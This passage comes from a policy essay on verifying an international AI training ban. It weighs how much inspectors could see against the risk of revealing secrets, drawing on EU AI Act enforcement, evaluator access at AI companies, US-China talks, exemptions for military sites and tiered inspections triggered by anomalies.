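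In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States judged the monitoring too weak to show compliance but already too revealing to be safe. An AI treaty could have the same problem if negotiators limit records access so much that inspectors can't detect a disguised training run but still learn about customers and spare capacity.

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because a large training run needs many specialised chips that inspectors can count, while a small laboratory can grow dangerous organisms with ordinary equipment. But the commercial objection may be just as strong, since both industries depend on secrets that a visiting expert might understand. The American refusal also shows that business secrets can help to defeat an agreement even if they would be useless in a war. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves such secrets out, because it includes only information that would matter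 in a conflict.

### What companies and governments accept now

In Europe, some AI companies now have to answer questions about how they trained their models. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information that the Commission sent in late August. One concerned models' safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Recipients of the requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

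The Act covers some of the information that treaty inspectors would want. It requires technical documentation that includes the computational resources and time used to train a model. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, and Article 92 lets it request access through technical means, including source code. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the fine for a breach, such as inadequate security measures, can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

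These powers are a considerable change from May 2026. OpenAI had by then offered the Commission access to a new model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still working on secure facilities where it could test models itself. The Commission's requests mostly concern models and the companies that make them, and an account of every chip-hour in a data centre would be a much larger demand.

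In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun work under such an arrangement. The post gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions.

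Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Treaty inspectors could use a similar rule, so that other states would at least know when a host had withheld something.

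OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. This access is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

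Official contact between the United States and China on AI has not gone beyond talks. The two governments discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced further exchanges and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

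None of these commitments would let either country inspect the other's data centres. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. In the same article, the China specialist Paul Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If two governments have to negotiate over what to disclose about an accident, they are probably far from exchanging job logs.

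### Why a rival would get less than a regulator

The European requests and the evaluators' laptops are limited evidence of how much access states would grant one another. A company that gives its regulator a training record expects the regulator to use it to enforce the law, and can take the regulator to court for breaking confidentiality rules. A rival government might use the same record to catch up in AI or to plan a cyberattack, and no court could make it give the information back.

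Regulators and treaty inspectors also have different ways to deal with a refusal. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its turnover or restrict its model in the European market. If the United States or China turned treaty inspectors away, other states could impose sanctions but not fines. A company can also choose its voluntary evaluators and agree on terms with them, but under a treaty the inspectors would come from the state the company most wants to keep out.

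The European case is slightly more informative, because American and Chinese companies are dealing with a foreign authority. But they do so to keep their access to a large market, and the EU is not America's military rival. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it provides no evidence about the facilities where a state would most resist inspection.

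A government that feared AI enough to sign a training ban could order its companies to open their records, as governments ordered chemical companies to admit foreign inspectors, so current company behaviour doesn't set a firm upper limit on access either. Companies' present commitments show that they can give outsiders deep access and still protect customer data, but not that the US or Chinese government would allow the other's officials the same access.

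Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off. States could use a third party that reports only whether they are complying. Better sensors could let states learn more without the host's cooperation. Open societies may also find it easier to reach agreements with each other, though that is little help for an agreement between the United States and China.

A third party works only if both sides trust it, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. Sealed records would in effect replace the third party with computers that both sides have checked. The choice of inspectors still matters, and past practice has varied with the type of treaty. In a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral agreements used inspectors from the other state 95% of the time, while multilateral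 agreements used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. The draft treaty would combine the two, with an international technical body and a special role for American and Chinese inspectors.

### Less access at military sites

Article VII(5) of the draft provides for the lighter treatment of sensitive sites. The technical body would consider how likely a facility is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security, and could set stricter security rules for any foreign inspectors who enter. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. By contrast, a data centre that once trained the most advanced models might need closer monitoring than others.

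The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar compromise. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information for a later attack. They defend this gap, arguing that an agreement covering everything might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

The compromise is harder to defend for AI because an operator can easily move work between sites. A state could run a prohibited job at a military data centre while its commercial facilities passed every inspection. If the exempt sites held 1,000 H100s, the job would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

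Article VII(5) also relies on automated methods where foreign inspectors would have the least access. Until chips are secure enough for remote monitoring, verification at the most sensitive sites would depend on the least mature technology, or on simpler devices such as power meters outside the building.

One remedy would be to exempt a fixed number of chips instead of a category of buildings. A state could then protect its most secret work, but it couldn't expand the exemption by calling more sites military. Another would be to let the state choose between disclosure and physical limits. A military site could keep its job log closed if it divided its chips into isolated groups of 16, each of which would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each group could still reach the lower limit for further training of existing models in about 73 days, and would be poorly suited to military work that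 needs fast links, such as analysing video.

The unfairness that Scher and colleagues acknowledge could also weaken the treaty. The states with the most military AI would have the most exempt facilities, while a country with only commercial data centres would have to open all of them to inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived a greater inequality, and nearly every state has joined it. But five countries already had nuclear weapons when it was signed, whereas under a training ban, a state with few exempt chips might suspect that others were still trying to get ahead.

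### Deeper access after an anomaly

States could also start with little access and allow more only when something looks wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main layer, with inspections after anomalies, at a member's request, or as routine visits to the most important facilities. Some readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state would have to accuse a powerful neighbour. For the example facility, the steps might look like this:

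| Situation | Commercial site | Sensitive site |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Chip counts, power meters and a reduced job log | Chip counts, power meters and a sealed job log |
| Unusual readings on hundreds of chips for several hours | Inspectors see the log entries for those chips | Trusted computers test the sealed entries for those hours |
| The entries don't explain the readings | Trusted computers rerun the jobs | Trusted computers rerun the jobs inside the site |
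| The rerun fails or the operator refuses it | Inspectors read the code under supervision | One vetted inspector from each side reads the code, or the chips stay off |

*These steps are an illustration and do not appear in the draft treaty.*

This arrangement would keep most secrets from inspectors most of the time. The trigger has to be set high, because a sensitive detector watching 10,000 chips could raise thousands of false alarms a day. If each alarm opened a log, a rival could soon read most of the facility's records. An operator could also learn the trigger level and keep its training just below it, so inspectors would still need some random checks.

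Delay is less harmful if the operator has already sealed the records. Inspectors might need a week to get from an odd reading to a rerun. A 28-hour run would be over by then, but the evidence would remain. Without seals, the operator would learn from each step the inspectors took which records to alter next.

The treaty would also have to specify what a refusal means. Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces to protect his regime, but senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. An army that is complying with the treaty might likewise refuse to show inspectors its job log.

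With a fixed consequence, no one would need to guess the army's motive. If an operator could not resolve an anomaly at its site, the chips there would stay off until it did, whether it was guilty or only secretive. The draft's power-down rule could serve this purpose for most states, but the United States and China could each veto its use at their own military sites.
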